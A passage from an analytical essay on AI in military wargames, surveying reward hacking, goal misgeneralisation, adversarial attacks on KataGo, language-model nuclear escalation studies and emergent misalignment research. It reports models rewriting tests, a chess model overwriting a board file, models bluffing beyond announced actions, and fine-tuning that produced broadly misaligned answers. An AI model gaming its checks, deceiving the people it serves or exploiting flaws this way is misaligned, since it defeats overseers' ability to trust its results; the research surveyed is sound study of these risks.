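*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes two teams of agents trained to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers then learned to get over the walls with ramps, which would also work with real ramps. Play went through six phases of strategy as each team adapted to the other. In a later phase, the seekers stood on a box and rode it to the shelter, which worked only because the simulated physics let an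 agent push itself along while standing on something. Both tactics earned the same reward, so training gave the seekers no reason to prefer the one that would work outside the simulator.

Reasoning models, language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, also cheat at their tasks. Since 2025, developers and independent testers have caught such models rewriting the tests meant to check their code. In one chess experiment, a model that was losing to a stronger program overwrote the file that stored the position. A high score from a language model therefore needs the same scrutiny as one from a game-playing agent, though cheating of this kind doesn't by itself show that a model will behave badly in other work.

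### When the scoring measures something else

Simulators still have such faults. In CAGE Challenge 4, learning agents defend a computer network against a scripted intruder, and researchers compare the agents by their scores. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) found that part of the score has little to do with defence. The simulator deducts one point whenever an agent orders a "Restore", which rebuilds a computer from a clean copy. If the agent is busy with its previous action, the simulator silently ignores the order but deducts the point anyway.

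The two leading defenders, KEEP and H-MARL, have their own code to avoid sending orders while busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off that check in H-MARL, it carried out exactly the same actions, but its loss more than doubled, rising by about 146 points per episode. From the scores alone, a reader would have concluded that H-MARL had become far worse at protecting the network.

Rice and colleagues also replaced the standard intruder with one that took control of computers faster and spent more time doing damage. Both defenders lost about six times as many points. Some of this increase was unavoidable because the new intruder concentrates on the actions that make defenders lose points, so the defenders were not necessarily six times worse at their job. But anyone who had planned for a real attack using the standard score would have been badly unprepared. The researchers know of no defender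 in everyday use that learned its responses this way, and nearly all the evidence for such systems comes from simulators and small test networks.

### A coin in the wrong place

The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still ran competently but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

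The reward was correct and the game worked as designed. But running to the right and going for the coin had earned the same reward on every training level, so the agent could not learn from the reward which of the two behaviours mattered.

In another of their games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so it could use every key it found. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. A military supply agent trained only on campaigns short of fuel might likewise hoard fuel when there was plenty.

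Putting the coin in a random place on just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that an agent could cope with coins anywhere in the level after training with coins spread over only the last 20% of it. It is encouraging that training doesn't have to include every position, but the amount of variation needed differs from task to task. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, it kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

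*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that a different algorithm learned to pursue the coin, but only after practising, without any reward information, on levels where the coin had been moved. In all these experiments the researchers knew what to move because they had created the ambiguity themselves. An army training an agent on a detailed simulated battlefield wouldn't know which of its many features the agent relied on.

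### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

KataGo is a leading open-source program for Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. It learned by self-play and is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against a frozen copy of it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). An attacker could see how the copy would respond to any position, but could not inspect its internal numbers.

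Training the first attacker took only 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo, and the attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the literal scoring rules that KataGo used. The researchers blocked this tactic by stopping KataGo from passing too early, then repeated the attacker's training.

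The new attacker exploited a deeper weakness by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. Human experts could learn the trick and use it without a computer's help. The attackers were otherwise so weak that amateurs beat them.

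KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by adding ring positions to the training games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker but still lost to newly trained ones. One beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. Another captured a larger ring and beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions before each move.

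Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it when the defender examined 65,536 positions a move. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, won 81% when the defender examined 512 positions a move. They then tried a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, in case KataGo's older design caused the weakness. An attacker adapted to the new program beat it in 78% of games.

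In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that KataGo now evaluated the vast majority of the problem positions correctly, but that the underlying research problem was "still unsolved". In August 2026 KataGo's training site announced that self-play was switching to transformer networks. Tseng and colleagues' results don't show whether the new networks have the weakness, because the newest version they attacked dates from May 2024. But their experiment with a transformer does suggest that changing the design won't remove it.

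### What an enemy could do with a copy

Suppose Blue's defence agent is as good at its job as KataGo is at Go. Red could beat it without becoming better at war, by getting a copy of the agent, perhaps from a crashed drone, and training an attacker against it for a small fraction of what Blue spent. Falco's win in the AlphaDogfight Trials doesn't show how it would have done against an opponent that had practised against it for months.

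Keeping the agent secret would help. The original Go attacker won only 2.5% of its games against the transformer program, compared with 78% after further training. But secrecy wouldn't protect the agent completely, because programs that learn by similar methods can share a weakness. Wang and colleagues' attackers also beat other superhuman Go programs that they had never trained against. Red could build an agent from published methods and look for weaknesses in that.

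A longer search also helps. According to *Beyond the Board*, one attacker's win rate against the December 2023 KataGo fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo examined 16 times as many positions. A staff planning next week's operation would have time for such a search, but a fighter in a dogfight would not.

These win rates can't be applied directly to war. Go has no luck, while in war a missile can miss, and a plan that depends on a long series of exact moves might then fail. On the other hand, an attacker in Go can only place a stone or pass, while Red can also use decoys, jamming and false radio traffic. Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it seemed an especially favourable setting for making an AI system robust.

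### What the remedies leave uncovered

Varying the simulator is the best-supported remedy for goal misgeneralisation. It also helps with simulator errors, since a trick that relies on one simulator's physics will probably fail in another with different physics. But it doesn't help with an error that all the simulators share. If none of them models a nuclear response, an agent can train in ten simulators and still learn to destroy the radar.

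A constraint forbids an action regardless of its score. If Blue puts early-warning radars on a list of forbidden targets, the agent can't choose Plan C, however many Red units it destroys. Blue then doesn't have to decide how many points to deduct for escalation, but it does have to keep the list accurate. If the list names only the radar, the agent may still cut off its electricity. If Blue has mislabelled the site as an ordinary air-defence radar, the constraint won't apply. Forbidding attacks on any radar would solve the labelling problem, but it would also protect the radars that guide Red's missiles towards Blue's aircraft.

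Human reviewers can catch what a reward omits if they know enough to recognise it. In the river crisis, the commander's page had a score and a paragraph of explanation, but the commander might not have learned from them what the radar was for. Reviewers can't just reject strange plans, because Eurisko's winning fleet also looked strange. Reviewing ordinary games wouldn't have revealed KataGo's weakness, since it appears only when an opponent sets up the right position.

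Training a new opponent against the finished agent can expose such a weakness, and it is the closest available substitute for an enemy who is looking for one. It also takes a lot of computing. In the nine-round contest, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computing on the attackers as on the defenders. An army would have to repeat the test whenever it retrained the agent, because the same training procedure can produce very different results. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP from three random starting points, the average losses ranged from about 190 to 317 points.

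A new opponent also trains in the same simulator and for the same reward. If the simulator has no decoys, the opponent will never use one. And because it tries only to lower Blue's score, the opponent won't reveal that Blue's plan destroys an early-warning radar if the reward gives that radar no value.

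## What language models do as advisers and players in crisis games

KataGo and the hide-and-seek agents needed a huge number of games to learn to play well. A language model can play Red in the river crisis straight away, because the designer only has to describe the crisis and ask for a move. Such games are easy to run, and researchers have used them to test how readily language models use nuclear weapons. The best-known result, from February 2026, is that AI players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. That figure is less reliable than it looks, and researchers disagree about why the models escalated.

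### How to build a crisis game for a language model

A language model retains nothing between requests, so an ordinary program has to run the game. Each turn, the program assembles a prompt, sends it to the model, extracts the move from the reply and works out the result.

The text opens with a role prompt, which tells the model whom it is playing. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) invented two leaders loosely inspired by the early Cold War. President Alpha is cautious and worries about looking weak, while Premier Beta is cunning, unpredictable and willing to take risks. The world state comes next and describes each side's forces, territory and knowledge of the enemy. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads against Beta's 347, but Beta has 140 army divisions against Alpha's 16.

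The model's only memory of the game is the history that the program pastes into the text. Payne's program listed what the opponent had announced and done over the last five turns, and it kept any serious nuclear deception in the text for longer. If a program leaves out a ceasefire offer from turn 2, the model will play as if nobody had made it.

The text also lists the permitted moves. Payne offered 30, arranged as a ladder from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Each rung has a number, from −95 to 1,000, but Payne showed the models only the descriptions. A fixed list makes games easy to compare, but a model can't call in a neutral mediator unless the list includes that move. Designers can instead let the model write its own moves, but then a person or program has to interpret them.

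An adjudicator works out the result of the players' moves. Payne used a formula for this. In an influential 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, another language model read each day's moves and wrote an update on the state of the world. A formula treats the same moves consistently but can handle only those its author foresaw. A language model can rule on almost anything, including an order to bribe the guards on the bridge, but its rulings on the same order may vary.

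The program also keeps a log. Payne's recorded 90 items a turn, and the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning in all. This reasoning may not explain the moves, since a model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice. Payne therefore made each model assess the crisis and forecast the opponent's move in writing before choosing its own move, so that the reasoning could at least affect the choice. Even so, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, often wrote, correctly, that its position was getting worse and then did little about it.

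### Translators, opponents and planners

The Johns Hopkins laboratory's GenWar project uses language models in two main ways. One is GenWar Sim, in which a player types an intended action in ordinary language and the software turns it into a simulation that AFSIM can run. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) says a human analyst normally has to write out how the different platforms will behave. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, GenWar Sim delivers results in a fraction of the time older methods took. Even novices can use the software, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim*.

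Novices who use the simulator through a language model may not notice when the model mistranslates an order. Suppose that a player types "keep the reserves out of sight", and the model places them 5 kilometres from the river instead of 20. AFSIM will then calculate the outcome correctly, but for the wrong position. An experienced analyst might notice the mistake in the input file, but a novice is unlikely to open it.

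The other tool, GenWar TTX, is for tabletop exercises, in which senior people talk through a crisis. AI agents advise the human players or play the enemy's leaders. Johns Hopkins APL quotes Edward White, who leads the project, on running "potentially hundreds of wargames in a matter of days" and looking for patterns in the results. The laboratory is describing its own product and gives no accuracy figures.

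Breaking Defense reported in 2025 that parts of the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies had asked the laboratory to adapt GenWar and its Strategic AI Gaming Engine (SAGE) for classified networks, where the tools would have secret data about America's adversaries. This would give a model playing a Russian general more information about Russian forces, but wouldn't necessarily make it behave more like one.

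Thunderforge brings AI agents closer to real operations. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, chose the company Scale AI to lead the project in March 2025. The model is meant to serve as an adviser, helping the staffs of major American commands draft and compare plans, while an officer makes the decision.

The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes an experiment that tested language models in several roles. The centre, in Norway, ran the wargame Frontlines of Rasputitsa on 28 November 2025. When AI played the whole game by itself, it produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. When it worked with people, it was good at teaching the rules but worse at applying them accurately. It followed the rules significantly better after the organisers gave them to it in a structured format.

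The centre published no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how many mistakes remained. But the pattern is a warning, because readers of a well-told story can miss an impossible move, such as a tank battalion crossing a river without a bridge. Instructors at the US Army War College let a language model help judge students' plans because it allowed them to use fewer rules. War Room explains that strict rules had taken over the earlier games and crowded out the learning. Loose rulings suit a classroom where students can argue with them, but an analyst comparing 200 games needs the same rule to apply in each.

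Panda and Reddie object to wargames without people, but they suggest that language models could support games with human players by writing scenarios, preparing answers to questions the players might ask, and searching hundreds of pages of notes after a game. None of these tasks requires a model to reason like a head of government. Analysts would still have to check what the models find in the notes, since the language models in Global 21 were unreliable at identifying which events mattered.

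### The experiments of 2024

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes how Rivera's game worked. Eight imaginary nations, all played by the same language model, went through a crisis lasting 14 simulated days. Each day they picked from 27 actions, from opening negotiations to launching a nuclear attack. The game started with either a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, and ran each simulation ten times.

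All five models escalated at the start, and none reduced tensions over the course of a simulation. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The researchers found no pattern that predicted when a model would escalate. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and was the only model that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely.

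The scoring system affects how these results look. A peaceful move scored −2 and a nuclear attack scored 60, so it took 30 peaceful moves to cancel one nuclear attack. That weighting may fairly reflect how bad a nuclear attack is, but it means that a model that nearly always makes peaceful moves and very occasionally launches a nuclear attack can have a higher average score than one that steadily makes aggressive moves.

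Lamparth and colleagues' *Human vs. Machine* compared language models with national-security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the possible actions, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario shifted their answers. According to Payne's summary, the models also failed to respond meaningfully to differences in the opponent's character. That is a serious weakness in a program meant to stand in for a particular enemy leader.

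These models are several generations old, so their rates of escalation are weak evidence of how current models behave. The comparison with people is still valuable because most later, larger studies don't include one.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne's tournament used three newer models, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model issued a statement of its intended action and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the statement.

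Nine games had no deadline and could run to 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline won. The table counts each model's game against itself as two, one for each side, so every model has 14 games. It counts only wins against other models.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed the tactical nuclear threshold | 12 of 14 (86%) | 11 of 14 (79%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
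| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Only one of the three all-out wars was deliberate. When a model chose a nuclear move, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of raising it one to three rungs on the escalation ladder, to represent a technical failure or a disobedient officer. This rule turned two of GPT-5.2's choices, a final nuclear warning and a campaign of several tactical strikes, into attacks on the enemy's capital and cities. Gemini chose such an attack itself, on the fourth turn of a game in which its prompt warned of an imminent nuclear strike.

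Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The program told a model when its own move had been an accident but did not tell its opponent. Payne found no case in which a model explained to its opponent that it hadn't meant to escalate, even though the prompts invited the models to consider doing so.

Eight of the 30 available moves were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. In 658 choices, no model chose any of them. The mildest move any model chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which happened 45 times. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

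The scoring formula makes the models' reluctance to concede less puzzling. Each turn, the side that chose the higher rung gained territory, and it gained more when the gap was larger. A side that offered a ceasefire while its opponent attacked would therefore lose ground. The game was also zero-sum, so no treaty could leave both sides better off. A threat against the enemy's cities received its full weight in the formula only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The models didn't see the formula's numbers, but they did see territory change hands after every turn. A player that wanted to win had good reason not to concede, and a human player might have reached the same conclusion.

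The games also included a lot of deception. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Its actions went further than it had announced in 70% of cases at middle levels and 60% at high levels. In one game it announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward and then threatened the enemy's cities. Payne had separated announcements from actions so that he could study bluffing, and the only penalty for bluffing was a worse reputation with the opponent. The result shows that a model can bluff an enemy in a game that allows it. It doesn't show whether a model would mislead its own commander, which was the worry in the river crisis, because Payne's games had no advisers.

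A deadline changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than that of the other models. In a typical game without a deadline, it went no further than deploying tactical nuclear weapons. When there was a deadline, it typically reached a level between threatening the enemy's cities and issuing a final warning. Payne thinks human feedback had trained the model to avoid escalation, but only up to a point, and that the prospect of certain defeat pushed it past that point. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

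The two sets of games differed in more than the deadline. One of the deadline prompts included the words "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations". Another included the instruction that, with the regime facing destruction, "all options must be considered". A model that follows instructions might well have escalated in response to this wording even with unlimited time.

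The scenario about mining rights is better evidence for Payne's view, because its prompt didn't mention nuclear weapons. The prompt set a deadline of 15 turns, after which whoever held more territory would get all the minerals. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn of one of these games, wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won with a nuclear strike. But this prompt also gave the model a much clearer objective than the open-ended scenarios did, so the objective may have mattered as much as the deadline.

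### Where the 95% comes from

Payne's paper uses the figure of 95% for two different things. In the overview of the results, it is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as announcing that they were considering using nuclear weapons. In a later passage, it is the share of games with tactical nuclear use. Commentators, including Panda and Reddie, have repeated the second version. Payne's appendices don't list the games with nuclear use, but the results for each model show how many there could have been.

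Of the 42 sides in the 21 games, 32 (12 + 11 + 9) crossed the tactical threshold. The other 10 could have faced each other in at most five games, so there were at most five games in which neither side crossed. There was at least one such game, because GPT-5.2's game against itself never went beyond signalling. At least one side therefore crossed the threshold in 16 to 20 of the 21 games, or 76% to 95%. Payne's figure is possible only if this happened in every game except GPT-5.2's game against itself.

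A model may count as having crossed the threshold without using a weapon. The threshold is 450, the number for a nuclear strike on a military target, but threatening to destroy the enemy's cities is 850. Payne says that on three occasions a model threatened a strategic strike before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

These moves also look more common when measured by the share of games that include one than by the share of decisions. Payne lists 28 choices at or above the threshold that were made early enough for the opponent to respond on a later turn. Even if both sides made another such choice on the final turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of 658 choices, or about 11%. The models usually chose something less drastic, although a single nuclear strike is enough to cause a disaster.

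The opponent backed down after only 4 of those 28 moves (14%), according to Payne's appendix. The body of his paper gives 18%. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), his summary for general readers, gives 25%, which in the paper is the rate for all nuclear-level moves, including mere signalling. On any of these figures, nuclear threats and strikes rarely made an opponent retreat, but their disagreement is a reason not to put much weight on any one percentage.

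### Training text or the objectives of the game

Panda and Reddie attribute escalation to training text full of threats. They add that governments overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence works only if the enemy believes their threats. Officials voice their doubts in private, and those discussions seldom reach the training data, so a model could learn the threats without the doubts. They offer this as a plausible explanation and don't claim to have demonstrated it. They also suggest that strategists should write more about how to end a nuclear crisis, partly because future models will be trained on it.

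League and Dawson proposed a different cause in War on the Rocks in September 2026, concluding that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than the model's disposition. In the first game of their simulated border dispute, the two states staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, but neither state staged a demonstration. The dispute turned nuclear only when Red had to settle it on its own terms.

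League and Dawson ran each version of their game only a few times, and they acknowledge that this can establish little. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Its players at first set their own goals, and they could write any move they liked. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered.

These explanations are compatible. An instruction to settle a border dispute on one's own terms doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so the model has to make the connection between that goal and those weapons itself. It may well have learned to do so from decades of writing on deterrence.

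Payne's results suggest that escalation depends on both the model and the scenario. In his scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going past signalling. But GPT-5.2's behaviour varied greatly between scenarios, so its training can't fully explain how it played.

Panda and Reddie read Payne as suggesting that training on human feedback makes models prone to escalate, but he argues nearly the opposite, that it restrains them until the pressure gets too great. Rivera's results fit Payne's argument, because GPT-4-Base, the one model without such training, escalated most. But one model is weak evidence, and GPT-4-Base also had less training in following instructions, which could have made its moves more erratic.

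### What fifty extra words did

Elbaum and Panter tested how much a user can change a model's behaviour without retraining it. They reran the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model whose developers had done little to discourage harmful answers. They added an instruction of fewer than 50 words to the original prompt of about 1,800 words, telling the model to think about strategies for de-escalation before choosing. The average escalation score fell 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear actions disappeared from all ten runs.

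Lowering the temperature almost to zero cut the escalation score by 48%. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely next word, so some of the original escalation depended on random variation in the model's choice of words.

Another of their additions to the prompt was a short summary of research on escalation, which said, for example, that an adversary may see new weapons as a threat. The score fell by only 8%. This is weak evidence against Panda and Reddie's hope that models trained on better texts will escalate less. But adding 50 words to a prompt is very different from training a model on thousands of books, so they could still be right.

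Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their evidence is limited to one small model and ten runs per condition. The average escalation score also rose during the game under every treatment. On the last day it reached 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction and 11.1 without it. The score didn't measure whether a nation achieved its aims, so a model that gave up the bridge on the first day would have scored very well. Their experiment does show that a model's rate of escalation depends on its prompt and settings, so quoting a rate for the model alone is misleading.

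### A broader test of newer models

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger test that August, putting multiple-choice questions to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM, ERNIE and Qwen. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording to create 9,514 prompts and gave each prompt to every model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

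Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, and together with nuclear use they made up 8% of ERNIE's answers and 23% of GLM's. Most nuclear-armed states have said that people will stay in control of these weapons, so a model's influence is likely to come through advice. An adviser that suggests a nuclear threat in one answer in five could make such threats seem ordinary.

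The test also bears on the dispute about causes. In some prompts, the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. The wording therefore had some effect, but a much smaller one than League and Dawson saw, perhaps because their instruction set a goal, whereas these sentences described a danger.

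Changing the name of the country had a larger effect. The models chose a nuclear option about 10% of the time on average when advising the United States, and 31% of the time when advising North Korea. The scenarios and options were the same, so the difference must come from what the models had learned about the two countries. This is some of the best evidence that training text affects the models' choices, although it concerns text about particular states more than text about strategy in general. The difference isn't necessarily a fault, because North Korea's real policy may be more inclined to nuclear threats, and in a quarter of the answers for China that the researchers read closely, the model cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

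Elbaum and Panter report that a team Jensen also led had earlier put 400 questions to language models and found them most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. That team tested older models and measured escalation of all kinds, so both results can be correct. But the United States comes out lowest in the newer result, so the earlier finding can't be assumed to hold for language models in general.

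The low rate of nuclear use seems to contradict Payne's tournament partly because it is counted per turn, while Payne's results are counted per game. A model with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would have a 28% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁶) of using one at least once in 16 turns, about the average length of Payne's games. Game length explains only part of the gap, because GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold in 64% of its games. Payne's models also faced an opponent that kept escalating, under rules that rewarded the higher rung.

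Neither study shows what a model would do on a real military staff. Jensen and colleagues asked single questions in English and had no human answers for comparison. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19% of the time, often to combine options or attach conditions to one. Four of the seven researchers work for Scale AI, the Thunderforge contractor, which has a commercial interest in how armed forces see language models. However, the findings would do little to promote the models, and the team has published its prompts and the models' answers so that others can check them.

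### Why a thousand runs can't remove a bias

Running a game more times can't correct a biased model, just as it can't correct a wrong missile figure in a combat simulation. If real leaders in Red's position would use a nuclear weapon in 5% of crises and a model playing Red does so in 30%, 1,000 games will usually give an estimate within 3 percentage points of 30%, which is still about 25 points above the leaders' rate. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher who weighs a steak a hundred times with his thumb on the scale.

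Running more games does help answer questions about the models themselves. GPT-5.2 crossed Payne's threshold in 9 of 14 games and Claude in 12 of 14, but that difference could easily be due to chance. A few hundred games with each model would show which one escalates more often under those rules.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly also reveals inconsistencies that a single answer can't show. In Jensen and colleagues' test, all five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. DeepSeek gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 42% of them. Two staff officers who asked DeepSeek the same one of these questions might therefore get different advice on whether to threaten a nuclear strike. Consistent advice can also be wrong. Gemini was the most consistent, with five matching answers on 72% of prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

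Comparing models from different companies can show that one of them is unusual, but it won't reveal a bias they share, and models trained on much the same books may well share several. To detect shared biases, researchers need a comparison from outside the models, and the best available is people playing the same game. Those people have no experience of a war between two nuclear-armed states that turned nuclear either, and they know that nobody will die in a game.

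### The models did not train on these games

In all these experiments, the researchers gave trained models a prompt and recorded what they did. Playing didn't change the models' weights, the numbers that determine how they respond. Claude adjusted to an opponent's bluffing because the program had included the opponent's earlier moves in the prompt. The program stopped sending those moves when the game ended, so Claude began the next game exactly as it had begun the last.

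Unlike a reinforcement-learning agent, the language models in the escalation studies did not keep what they learned, so the studies can't show that wargame training makes a model more aggressive, in the game or elsewhere. Payne does discuss how training affected GPT-5.2, but he means the general training OpenAI gave it before the tournament.

Developers could still train models on games like these. Payne has put his code and full results online, and a developer could reward a model for the moves that won. In his tournament, those included gaining an opponent's trust and then escalating further than announced.

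## Whether training to win changes behaviour outside the game

If a developer rewarded a language model for the moves that won Payne's games, the training would change the model's weights, and the model would use those changed weights in later tasks. Researchers can test the hypothesis that training a model to defeat simulated opponents makes deception, aggression or rule-breaking more likely in tasks where nobody asked for such behaviour.

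A bluff in poker is not evidence that training to win changes a model's behaviour outside the game, because bluffing is part of poker. A lie to a user is not evidence either if the model lied to users just as often before the training. The hypothesis concerns behaviour in other tasks, so it goes further than goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent pursues the wrong goal in a new version of the task it was trained on.

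### What a fair test needs

Suppose a language model was trained to play Red and now summarises intelligence reports for Blue's commander. It slants 6% of its summaries towards the plan it recommends. The engineers have a copy from before the training summarise the same reports, and it slants 2% of them.

The rise of 4 percentage points doesn't yet show that fighting an opponent was the cause, because any further training can weaken what a model learned earlier about honesty. The engineers also need a control, which is a third copy that trains for just as long, by the same method, on a task with no opponent. Evacuating civilians in the same simulator would be a good choice, since it uses the same maps and the same military vocabulary. If the control slants 5% of its summaries, the opponent accounts for only 1 point of the rise:

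(6 − 2) − (5 − 2) = 1

An effect that small is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 6% from one of 5%, the engineers would need about 8,000 summaries from each copy. They would also have to repeat the training from several random starting points, because two runs of the same procedure can produce quite different models.

Summaries are a suitable test because a commander wants them to be honest. A second wargame would be a much weaker test, since its rules might also reward deception.

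### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence that narrow training can change a model's behaviour elsewhere comes from training on computer code. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took OpenAI's GPT-4o and trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model about unrelated things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. This spread from a narrow task to broad misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment.

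Betley's controls make the result more persuasive. A copy trained on secure code behaved normally, so practice at coding wasn't the cause. Another copy was trained on the same insecure code, but the users in its training data wanted the code for a computer security class, so the assistant wasn't harming someone who trusted it. That copy also behaved normally.

This suggests that a model playing Red openly, in a game where both sides may bluff, is at less risk than one that learns to mislead the person it works for.

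Researchers disagree about the mechanism. Li, Dai and colleagues point out in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) that Betley's team said little about the cause beyond a vague reference to a "malicious persona" that the model picked up from the code. Other researchers later found patterns of activity inside models that seem to correspond to such a persona. They could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by adjusting these patterns.

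Li, Dai and colleagues think the effect is ordinary generalisation. They fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and data, then asked each one 822 questions from real chatbot users. Before the training, they had measured how close each question was to the training examples in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering and 0 no relationship). When the researchers kept the content of the examples but changed their format, for example by turning bad medical advice into a computer function, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%.

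Li, Dai and colleagues tested the persona explanation by prompting models to act evil without fine-tuning them. The models' harmful answers had no consistent relation to distance, and the researchers conclude that fine-tuning doesn't simply make a model adopt an evil character. This part of their case is weaker because one of the four models showed almost the same pattern under the evil prompt as after fine-tuning.

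Training on insecure code does affect a model's answers about other things, but engineers should look for this kind of effect mainly in tasks that resemble the training. A model trained to write misleading messages as Red would be more likely to slant a staff report than a recipe, because the report is more like the messages it was trained to write.

A second critique concerns how robust the effect is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in one model by training it on risky financial advice, then alternated between good and bad advice. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure the model, and further bad advice no longer corrupted it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and bad advice could corrupt the model again. Rao and colleagues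 claim only that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust emergent misalignment is, not that it is absent.

The same mistake would be easy to make with a wargame. If Red's orders are one line long and the control's evacuation plans fill a page, the two copies could end up behaving differently because of length alone.

The models in all these experiments learned by imitating examples, whereas an agent in a wargame would learn from rewards. The closest evidence comes from a 2025 Anthropic experiment led by Monte MacDiarmid, which Li, Dai and colleagues list among the settings that produce emergent misalignment. The model learned to cheat on programming tasks through reinforcement learning, and then misbehaved more widely. Telling it during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, much as the security class had in Betley's experiment. An agent that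 learns to win by exploiting a faulty simulator could therefore also misbehave outside the game, particularly if its instructions had told it to play fair.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

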